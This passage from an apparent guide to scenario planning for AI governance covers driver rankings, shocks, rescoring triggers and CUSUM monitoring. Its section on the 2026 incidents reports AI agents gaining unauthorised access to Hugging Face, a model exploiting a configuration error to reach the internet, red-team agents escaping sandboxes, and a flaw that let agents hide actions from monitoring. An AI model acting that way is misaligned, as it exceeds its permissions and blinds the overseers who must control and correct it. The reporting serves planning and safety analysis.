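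Citizen participation shows how much the form of a question can affect a ranking. It came last of the five aspects above. When the experts instead picked the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten, the lack of ways for citizens and civil society to participate came second on points. A statement that the EU will set up new participatory mechanisms, such as citizen panels, scored 4.14 out of 5 for desirability but only 2.82 for probability. These answers are compatible because the questions had different wordings and different rival options, but the last-place result applies only to the question that produced it.

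A team can test wording by giving each of two versions to a random half of the panel. With ten experts, each half has five people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. It is easier to try the questions on three or four colleagues and ask them to explain their answers aloud, and this would probably have caught the misreading.

How finely a team divides its list can move a driver several places. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks and named the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8%. Disinformation and influence was named by 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality by 21.6%. Disinformation is one way to lose a shared sense of reality, so another team might well have merged those two.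 The merged risk would have been named by between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both, and could easily have come first.

Splitting a subject into several items divides its votes, but when a panel scores each item, splitting can give the subject extra places near the top. Saeri and colleagues list "dangerous capabilities" separately from "weapons and cyberattacks" and acknowledge that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The two risks tie on mean severity, and a planner who used both as axes would be counting much of the same uncertainty twice.

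The same thing happens when a team scores options against a collection of scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios once used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, were about terrorism. If every scenario counted equally, terrorism would account for 80% of the total weight.

The scale matters partly because someone has to define its steps. During a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a "catastrophic" risk from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They warn that small changes in such definitions could move individual risks above or below their reference level, a 10% chance of catastrophe.

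Mengesha and colleagues chose three-point scales because they had few raters and preferred a reliable order to a detailed but noisy one. That makes sense if raters can't tell a 6 from a 7. But on a three-point scale, moving from 2 to 3 covers half the range, so one borderline judgement can greatly affect the ranking.

### Changing the rule

A team that multiplies importance by uncertainty still has to choose whether to average the panel's scores before or after multiplying. Suppose half the panel gives a driver 5 for importance and 1 for uncertainty, and the other half gives it 1 and 5. Both averages are 3, and multiplying them gives 9. Multiplying each person's scores first gives 5 for everyone, so the average is 5. A driver that everyone scores 2.5 on both scales gets 6.25 either way, so it ranks below the first driver if the team averages first and above it if the team multiplies first.

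Weights are another choice. A team can give importance a weight of w, give uncertainty the rest, and see what happens as w changes:

score = w × importance + (1 − w) × uncertainty

For the five drivers that the invented panel scored earlier, cooperation ranks first when w is below about 57%, and capability progress ranks first above that. Reasonable people could therefore choose different weights and disagree about first place, but they would get the same top two drivers, and so the same pair of axes, for any w between 25% and 85%.

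Kendall's tau summarises how similar two rankings are. For every pair of drivers, check whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in the opposite order, and there are no ties, then:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Five drivers make ten pairs. Swapping two neighbours anywhere in the ranking reverses one pair and leaves nine unchanged, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Only a swap between second and third place changes which drivers form the axes of a 2x2, so a team should report both tau and whether a different driver entered the top two.

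Mengesha and colleagues tried several rules in a pilot on planning for AI crises, published in August 2026. They ranked capabilities that a government might need in a crisis, such as the power to cut off an AI system's deployment, and not drivers. They rated each capability's effectiveness and side effects in scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They then ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one met a rule:

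| Rule | What a capability must do to count in a scenario |
| --- | --- |
| No-regret | Apply to the crisis and help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, with only financial and operational costs |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

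Most of the rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action at or near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, where containing an AI system's deployment came first, meeting the rule in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in 4%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern holds, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on a strategy.

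The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the five rules set the same minimum for effectiveness, and the one rule with a higher minimum reordered the list. The pilot also covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each capability. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether another panel would agree, and the team calls the results illustrative. A planner can still copy the procedure, preferably with rules that differ more from one another.

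### Tiers instead of ranks

When the gaps are as small as the 1.2 points in the invented example, a team should publish three tiers: drivers that clearly belong at the top, drivers that clearly don't, and those in between. The team can use the bootstrap to form them. For example, a driver that reaches the top two in at least 90% of resamples could go in the first tier, and one that does so in fewer than 10% could go in the last. These percentages are arbitrary, so the team should choose them before looking at the results.

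Even a large panel may need tiers. These are the five most severe risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues, assuming that nobody takes extra measures against them:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
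| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severities are so close that their order means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more. All five intervals overlap, but estimates with overlapping intervals can still differ by more than noise would explain. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 if the two estimates are independent. That gap is probably real, although the evidence for it is weaker because five risks make ten pairs to compare.

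Competitive dynamics is within about one and a half standard errors of both, so it could share a tier with either, even though those two probably belong in different tiers. Setting the boundaries between tiers always involves some judgement, and a team should say which drivers were close to a boundary.

These intervals don't account for the instability that comes from using a different panel for each risk. The experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list. Both the raters and the question changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

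A team that groups drivers into tiers still has to choose its axes, but it can no longer pretend that the scores determine the choice. If one driver is clearly first and three share the second tier, the team can pick whichever of the three is least correlated with the first or matters most to the decision at hand. If the choice still seems arbitrary, the team can sketch scenarios that pair the first driver with each of the three.

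## How shocks change a ranking

A driver's score can change because of noise or because of a shock, which is an event that changes a driver's importance, its uncertainty or the list of drivers within a short time. A team can tell the two apart more easily if it works out what an event ought to change before anyone scores the drivers again. There are five possible effects, and one event can have several of them:

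- It settles a driver, as a treaty would settle US–China cooperation. Uncertainty falls while importance stays the same.
- It raises a driver's importance, because the answer to the focal question now depends more on how that driver turns out.
- It ties two drivers together, so that they no longer vary independently.
- It adds a driver that nobody had listed.
- It breaks the measure that people use to follow a driver. The driver hasn't changed, but people know less about it.

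### Two shocks to the same five drivers

Suppose the United States and China sign a firm agreement, and the invented panel that scored the five drivers earlier lowers the uncertainty of cooperation from 4.4 to 2.5. Cooperation's product then falls from 18.48 to 10.50 (4.2 × 2.5).

Suppose instead that a developer releases an open-weight model almost as good as the best closed ones. A licensing law that covered only closed models would miss much of what people can use, so the panel raises the importance of the model gap from 3.6 to 4.4. Its product rises to 17.60 (4.4 × 4.0).

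| Driver | Before | After the agreement | After the open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China cooperation | 18.48 (1st) | 10.50 (5th) | 18.48 (1st) |
| Capability progress | 17.28 (2nd) | 17.28 (1st) | 17.28 (3rd) |
| Model gap | 14.40 (3rd) | 14.40 (2nd) | 17.60 (2nd) |
| Chip supply | 14.08 (4th) | 14.08 (3rd) | 14.08 (4th) |
| Public opinion | 12.16 (5th) | 12.16 (4th) | 12.16 (5th) |

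Each shock replaces one of the two axes, although the agreement seems to change the ranking far more than the open model does. Kendall's tau between the old and new orders is 0.2 after the agreement and 0.8 after the open model. Both times, the model gap becomes an axis by a lead of 0.32 points, well within the sampling error of a small panel.

Cooperation drops out of the top two once its uncertainty score falls below about 3.43 (14.40/4.2), which can happen even if the panel doesn't believe the treaty is secure. The writers should then include the treaty in every story and perhaps add a separate one in which it collapses.

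The result for the open model is more fragile. Its release might also make the panel more certain that the gap will stay small. If that lowered the model gap's uncertainty from 4.0 to 3.9, its product would be 17.16, and capability progress would remain an axis.

The table can't show two drivers becoming correlated. Suppose the agreement lets China buy American chips as long as it admits inspectors. If cooperation and chip supply then go the same way 90% of the time, two of the four stories become very unlikely, even though all ten scores could stay the same.

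A new driver has no row in the table. If the panel added developers' control over their own AI agents, with an importance of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 4.0, that driver would score 18.0, rank second and replace capability progress as one of the axes.

### DeepSeek and a new president

The closest real case to the invented open model is R1, an open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 roughly matched an existing closed model, so it was stronger evidence about who could build such models, and how soon others could download them, than about how fast the frontier was moving. A panel could reasonably have raised the importance of the model gap and kept its rating of capability progress unchanged.

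Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive did not shift to earlier dates after DeepSeek's release. The median date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from 14 October 2026 at the end of December 2024 to 2 May 2027 by 18 July 2025. Much else happened in those months, so these forecasts are a poor way to measure the release's effect.

The only published comparison of rankings is between the UK Government Office for Science's two lists of drivers. Access to AI was on both lists, but they had no scores that could show whether it had become more important.

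Donald Trump also returned to the White House that month and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This changed the answer to the question of how tightly frontier AI will be governed. The driver behind the change is who controls the federal government. The November 2024 election settled the presidency only until January 2029, so a team can treat the president as fixed for a question about 2027 but not for one about 2030.

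Policy also changed within the same presidency. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). His opposition to a broad federal law has been steadier. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for one. Planners should be slow to assume that an executive order has settled a driver, since the next order can reverse it.

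### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then reviewed what its models had been doing and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

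A shock's effect on a ranking depends on which drivers the team has already listed. The five-driver table has no row for developers' control over their own agents, so that team would add a driver in response to the incidents. The Government Office for Science already had security on its list, so its experts would rate that driver as more important or more uncertain.

The end of the pause is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, though OpenAI says it found no route that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitoring. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's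 internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A panel would have good reason to keep the uncertainty score high.

The political response was quick but weak. On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an in-house team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duties, penalties or supervising agency. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating several AI companies, and a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws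 apply to them.

Crowell & Moring even sees the accord as a step towards lighter regulation than the order of June, which came before the July incidents. A planner who expected an alarming incident to produce strict rules would so far have been wrong about the United States. (Unauthorised access to computers is still a long way from the disaster at the far end of the accident axis, so this is weak evidence about what a disaster would do.)

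The accord has become more definite since then. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Doing all this would show that the companies carried out a voluntary promise in its first few months, but not whether governments will make such controls compulsory by 2030.

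### When the measure breaks

Many people follow AI progress through METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models have now reached the top of METR's scale. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says METR hasn't been able to design standardised tasks long enough to challenge them. All anyone can say is that these models often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

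Progress can appear to slow when a measure reaches its ceiling. Suppose the true horizon is 12 hours and doubles every four months, and the longest tasks in the test take 24 hours. After a year the true horizon is 96 hours, but the test still can't measure anything above 24. Someone who took the results literally would conclude that progress had stopped after four months.

A team that knows about the ceiling could still rank capability progress differently. If the panel raised its uncertainty score from 3.6 to 3.9 because the evidence had become thinner, the product would be 18.72 and capability progress would come first. Whether the panel should do this depends on what it means by uncertainty. Derbyshire and colleagues' measure scores how complete the evidence is, so losing a good indicator makes the driver more uncertain. A panel that scores how far apart the possible outcomes are has less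 reason to change its score.

The time horizon was also a limited guide before it reached the ceiling. Wiblin explains that it covers mostly well-specified tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and that METR compares models with people who have never seen the code. An employee who knew the code well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Some forecasters have already added other measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

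### Attention and forecasts can move separately

How much people talk about a driver, what probabilities they give and where they would rank it are three different things. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was in line with the existing trend in capabilities, but Wiblin says the public saw it as a huge flop. The mood changed again in December, when programmers found that a new generation of coding agents could finish substantial projects alone. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called such agents slop in October, but two months later he wrote that they were shaking his profession. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index continued to rise at the faster pace that began in September 2024.

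Forecasters also came to expect AGI later in 2025, but they had better reasons than the general mood. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, thinks the main reason was that models trained to reason about mathematics and code didn't become equally good at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement also seemed to come from giving them more time to think, which developers couldn't increase at the same rate again without many more chips. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a related reason. Progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there had been decent arguments that it would be much faster, and it wasn't. Forecasters can therefore move their dates later even when progress is rapid, if they had expected it to be faster still.

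The median date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus shows this drift and how it ended:

| Date of the forecast | Median date | Middle half of the probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
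| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median moved 16 months later, although AI improved quickly. This looks like growing pessimism, but a median date normally moves later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen, because forecasters have to remove the probability they had given to the dates that have gone by. Let F(t) be the old forecast's probability that the event happens by date t. If it hasn't happened by date s, and nobody has learned anything else, the new median is the date t at which:

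F(t) = (1 + F(s))/2

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. A smooth curve through these points gives it a chance of nearly 40% by 26 July 2026. The new median should then be the date at which the old forecast reached almost 70%, which is some time in 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028. Forecasters had moved their date by less than the calendar alone would have moved it, so they probably did take some account of the progress. (This treats the crowd as one consistent forecaster, which is only roughly right, because people join, leave and forget to update.)

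Between July and October 2026 the median moved almost a year earlier, which the passage of time can't explain. The forecast for the more demanding "general AI" also moved earlier. It had gone from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, according to Wiblin, but on Metaculus it went from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 by October. Those three months included new models as well as the incidents and the pause, so nobody can attribute the change to one event.

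The October figures also need some caution, because Metaculus forecasters gave a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI to dates that had already passed (those before 23 September 2026). Some may think that an existing system qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts. It is also unclear how many were forecasting the question's exact criteria rather than their own idea of AGI.

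Even a perfect forecast of AGI would not show how to rank the drivers of governance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two people can expect the same benchmark results and still disagree about AGI, because one thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A closer measure for governance is the Metaculus question on whether the United States will legally require cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. In June 2026, 59 forecasters put the chance at 85%. Checking the forecast again after the incidents would show how far expectations of regulation had moved.

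Nobody seems to have published scores for the same drivers from the same panel before and after a shock to AI. Saeri and colleagues' late-2025 survey of 24 risks would be a good baseline. Repeating it would show whether worries about dangerous capabilities had grown more than worries about risks less in the news. For now, there is good evidence that forecasts and moods changed in 2025 and 2026, but hardly any about whether rankings did.

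### The case that planners overreact

People judge an event as more likely when they can easily think of an example. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Wright and Goodwin) reports that topics the media have recently emphasised, such as terrorism, tend to reappear in the scenarios that teams write. *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire) calls this recency bias. Members of a panel held in the week after the July incidents would probably have been thinking about agents, whatever they thought about 2030.

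News coverage can also make one piece of evidence feel like several. Suppose a panellist thinks it equally likely that developers will find agents hard or easy to control. The chance of a serious incident in a given year is 60% if control is hard and 20% if it is easy. After one incident, the panellist should put the chance that control is hard at 75%. If they read four articles about it and treat each as a separate incident, they will reach almost 99%.

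A shock should also matter less to someone who expected it. In November 2026 a METR report led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some of them are overreacting and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. But he thinks they are revising in the right direction, and that many of them should have done so months earlier, when the AI companies described the pace of their own work. If so, the report contained little news, and the large revisions were mostly overdue.

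That is closer to underreaction, which other evidence also supports. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Wright and Goodwin cite Philip Tetlock's study of about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts, who were less willing than non-experts to change their views when faced with compelling contrary evidence. Todd's results are about a steady trend, however, so they don't show that people underreact to single dramatic events, and a panel that is slow to notice a trend could easily still overreact to a headline.

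### The case that rankings miss rare events

Multiplying importance by uncertainty gives rare disasters a low rank even if the panel is unbiased. Suppose the panel rates an AI accident that kills thousands of people 5 for importance but only 1.5 for uncertainty, because it is almost sure the accident won't happen by 2030. The product is 7.5, well below that of any of the five drivers in the table, so the team drops the accident or assumes in every scenario that it won't happen.

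Dropping one unlikely event may be reasonable, but dropping many can create a substantial risk that the scenarios omit something that happens. If a team drops 20 events, each with an independent 2% chance of happening by 2030, the chance that at least one happens is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Organisations have their own reasons to ignore rare events. Wright and Goodwin describe what Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call predictable surprises, in which the people in charge had the information they needed but failed to act. Prevention costs money now, its benefits are vague, and nobody gets credit for preventing a disaster. For example, Wright and Goodwin doubt that airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

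Some futures are harder to prepare for because nothing in the present points to them. Rowe and colleagues criticise horizon scanning, the continuous search for early signs of change, because it can find only futures that have already begun to leave evidence. A team that relies on it may therefore mistake a lack of signs for a lack of danger. They suggest imagining a future without asking whether there is evidence for it, then working out what signs would exist today if it were on its way, and looking for those.

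That improves the search, but it can't reveal signs that don't exist or that outsiders can't see. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI existed before outsiders could read about them.

The same team can also overreact to one kind of disaster and neglect others. A team that gives most of its attention to one kind, as FEMA did with terrorism, has little left for the rest, and the next disaster may be one of those. Putting the latest shock at the top of the ranking therefore doesn't solve the problem of rare events, and may make it worse.

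Wright and Goodwin recommend handling surprise events separately from the main scenarios. The team lists these events, for instance by having one group play an adversary, and filters the list by likelihood and impact. Wright and Goodwin also suggest asking people to assume that an extreme outcome has already happened and explain how it came about, because in one experiment this produced more causes than asking what might happen.

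The filter for likelihood is the weak point, because it reintroduces the judgement that led people to overlook these events. Wright and Goodwin also describe advice from crisis management research to choose a variety of crises that would require different responses. An AI ministry could follow this advice by picking one event that would require shutting down a data centre within hours, one that would require urgent talks with China, and one in which a dangerous open-weight model had already spread too widely to recall. It would then need to judge only whether its existing plans were adequate for each event, without estimating the event's likelihood.

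## When to rescore the drivers and when to rebuild the scenarios

Most events in the news require no change to a scenario set. A team that repeated its whole exercise after each one would never finish, but if it ignored them all, its advice would eventually be out of date. The team therefore needs some responses that take little work as well as some that take a lot, and it should decide in advance which events call for which.

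### Four responses, from cheapest to most expensive

| Response | What the team does | What stays the same | Rough effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record the event | Logs the event, its date and the drivers it might affect | Everything else | Ten minutes |
| Update the evidence | Corrects the facts, dates and measures behind the drivers and stories | Scores, axes and plots | A day or two |
| Rescore | Asks the panel to judge importance and uncertainty again | The list of drivers | Two or three weeks |
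| Rebuild | Draws up a new list, ranks it and writes new stories | Usually the focal question | Three to six months |

(The figures for effort are guesses for a team of three people.)

The team should start with the response that takes the least work and could still deal with the event. For example, when Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord in September 2026, an entry in the log would have been enough. If the companies hire the outside auditors they promised, the team should update its evidence, but it still won't need a panel.

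If rescoring changes an axis, the old stories no longer fit and the team has to write new ones. Writing is most of the work in a rebuild, so the team may as well make a new list of drivers before it starts writing. Before it asks the panel to score anything, the team should check that it has time for the rebuild that might follow.

### Six triggers and their tests

| What seems to have happened | Test | Response if the answer is yes |
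| --- | --- | --- |
| An outcome lies beyond the end of an axis | Is the world more extreme than any of the stories, and likely to be so at the date in the focal question? | Rebuild |
| A critical uncertainty is settled | Would most panellists now give one end of the axis less than a 10% chance? | Rescore, then rebuild if the driver is no longer an axis |
| Two axes move together | Do two of the four combinations now have a combined chance below 20%? | Rebuild |
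| A driver is missing from the list | Does it reach the top tier when the panel scores it alongside the others? | Rebuild |
| A measure has failed | Could the driver change a lot without the measure changing? | Update the evidence with a new measure |
| The decision has changed | Does the new decision depend on something that the list leaves out? | Rebuild (if the answer is no, rescore) |

The 10% and 20% are arbitrary, so the team should fix its own limits before it needs them.

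Rescoring doesn't help when an outcome lies beyond the end of an axis. Suppose the axis for the model gap runs from three months to two years, and then open-weight models overtake closed ones. The panel might score the model gap as before, but all four scenarios would still have closed models ahead. A lead of a few weeks wouldn't justify rebuilding the scenarios, because closed models could easily be ahead again by 2030.

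To count as settled, an uncertainty must also be resolved for the date in the question, so a treaty that either country can leave with six months' notice may not settle whether they will cooperate in 2030.

To find out whether two axes move together, the team has to ask the panel how likely each of the four combinations is. It should first ask this when it chooses the axes, so that it can compare later answers with the original ones. If both ends of each axis are equally likely and the two mismatched combinations have a combined chance of 20%, the correlation between the axes is 0.6.

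If a new driver ranks near the top, the team should rebuild the scenarios, beginning with people who haven't seen the old list, because other drivers may be missing too. If it ranks only in the middle, the team can add it to the list and keep the scenarios as they are.

When a measure fails, as METR's time horizon did when the best models reached the top of its scale, the team should look for a replacement before rescoring any drivers. Otherwise the panel's scores will reflect the missing measure as well as the driver.

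The list of drivers can stay the same when the decision changes. For example, if a ministry moves its question from 2030 to 2035, the drivers will probably be the same, but their scores may change because five more years are enough to build chip factories and power lines.

### The tests applied to the two shocks

In the invented example, the agreement between the United States and China cut cooperation's score by 8 points. The standard error of a gap was 1.8 points for the ten-person panel and would be about 2.5 points for a panel of five with the same spread. The drop is more than three times the larger standard error, so the team can be confident that cooperation should no longer be an axis.

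The scores don't determine what should replace it. The model gap leads chip supply by less than a fifth of a standard error, even for the larger panel. The model gap is still probably the better choice, because chip supply is closely tied to capability progress, the other axis.

After the release of the open-weight model, the model gap overtook capability progress by only 0.32 points. That difference is within the noise, so it doesn't justify a new axis. The model gap's own score rose by 3.2 points, so its importance may well have changed, but the panel hasn't shown that it now ranks above capability progress. The team could keep its four stories, add a paragraph to each about what happens if anyone can download a model close to the frontier, and revisit the question at the next review.

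Developers' control over their agents, a driver that nobody had listed, scored 18.0, which was 0.72 points above capability progress. That lead is also within the noise, but here the team should rebuild the scenarios whether the new driver ranks second or third, because a team that missed a driver this important may have missed others.

### Signposts and trigger values

Someone has to watch for these changes. Wulf and colleagues make monitoring the last of their six steps, but a team can prepare for it earlier by writing down what its scenarios assume. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method they developed at RAND for the US Army, which lists the assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is important if its failure would significantly change the plan, and vulnerable if something plausible could make it fail within the planning period.

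The planners then choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. They also look for ways to protect the assumption and ways to prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. For a scenario set, the assumptions would include "nobody can yet tell whether the United States and China will cooperate" and "cooperation doesn't depend on capability progress".

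Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and genuine, and found the first requirement harder to meet. In one of the Army's imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but the researchers thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts wouldn't prove this had happened. Signposts for technology were clearer, because a weapon has to be demonstrated before an army can use it, and the time between the two is fairly predictable. AI governance has both clear signposts, such as a chip factory that is visible years before it produces anything, and ambiguous ones, such as a friendly summit that may lead to nothing.

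A signpost is genuine if nobody is using it to mislead. An AI company's own figure for how much research its models do could help the company raise money, so the figure is a weaker signpost than a completed chip shipment or an outside test.

Dewar and colleagues also retell a success from Shell. The company was considering an expensive platform for a North Sea gas field, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally limited the Soviet Union to 35% of their oil and gas markets, but much more cheap Soviet gas could arrive if relations improved. Shell's planners therefore watched for Soviet reformers, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list before he came to power. This account comes from Peter Schwartz of Shell, and it leaves out how many other signposts the planners watched without result.

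A signpost needs a trigger value, the level at which a review or revision must begin. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method developed largely for Dutch water management, planners map several sequences of actions and switch between them when a signpost reaches its trigger value. For a sea defence, the signpost could be the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years and the trigger value 10 millimetres a year. A lower value would produce more false alarms, while a higher one might leave too little time to build.

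The same trade-off applies to scenarios. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption could fail, how much warning there would be and how long the response would take. Planners can wait if the warning would be long enough, or if there would be no warning but they could respond quickly after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now. Suppose a rebuild takes four months and a treaty could come into force two months after the first public sign of it. A ministry that can't go two months without up-to-date scenarios should draft the story about the treaty in advance.

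The team also has to assign the monitoring. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* treats this as a question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. The best person for the job may work outside the team. For example, a trade analyst will hear about a change in chip shipments long before a scenario writer does.

### Adding up small deviations

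A trigger value for a single reading catches a large jump but can miss a slow drift. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a technique from factory quality control that adds up small deviations until they pass a limit. To detect an increase, the team calculates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the latest reading, m is the reading the scenarios expect, and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the size of the change the team wants to detect. The total, S, never goes below zero, so a run of low readings can't hide a later increase. An alarm sounds when S passes a limit, h.

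Suppose a set assumes that open-weight models will stay three months behind closed ones, and the team wants to know if the gap grows to four. It sets k at 0.5 months, and it also has an ordinary trigger value of five months. (All these readings are invented.)

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in months | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
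| Running total | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

No reading reaches five months, so the ordinary trigger never goes off. CUSUM raises an alarm in the fifth quarter with a limit of 2 and in the seventh with a limit of 4.

The choice of limit depends on how long the set has to last. If the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one month, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 85 years, but it takes eight quarters on average to detect a gap that has grown to four months, which is too slow for a question about 2030. A limit of 2 detects the same gap in four or five quarters and gives a false alarm about once in ten years, which seems better. An ordinary trigger value with as few false alarms as the limit of 4 would take about 25 quarters to detect the gap.

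These figures assume the errors in successive readings are independent. If every reading comes from the same flawed benchmark, the errors will add up too, and false alarms will be more common. Many AI measures follow a steep trend, so m should be the value the scenarios imply for each quarter rather than a constant.

### Too many alarms

Each extra signpost adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team checks 20 independent signposts every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of reaching its trigger value when nothing important has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team held a review after every alarm, it would hold one in most quarters, and people would soon stop taking the reviews seriously.

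Requiring three alarms in the same quarter reduces the chance of a false review to about 7.5% per quarter, or roughly one every three years. But this rule can miss a real change that affects only one signpost. If a treaty set off a single alarm, a review would happen only if at least two of the other 19 signposts gave false alarms in the same quarter, which happens about 25% of the time. An event that can settle a driver by itself should therefore lead to a review even if there are no other alarms.

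The calculation also fails if the signposts are related. AI companies' revenue, chip orders and spending on data centres all depend partly on investors' mood, so one bad month on the stock market could set off all three. In an extreme case, the 20 signposts form four groups of five, and the five in each group always move together.

| Rule for holding a review | False reviews with 20 independent signposts | False reviews with four groups of five |
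| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one alarm | 64% of quarters | 18.5% of quarters |
| At least three alarms | 7.5% of quarters | 18.5% of quarters |
| Alarms in at least two groups | – | 1.4% of quarters |

With related signposts, the three-alarm rule is no better than a one-alarm rule, because whenever one alarm goes off, four others do too. Real signposts fall somewhere between the two columns. The team can solve most of this problem by grouping signposts that share a cause and counting groups instead of alarms.

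### Revising on fixed dates: AI 2027

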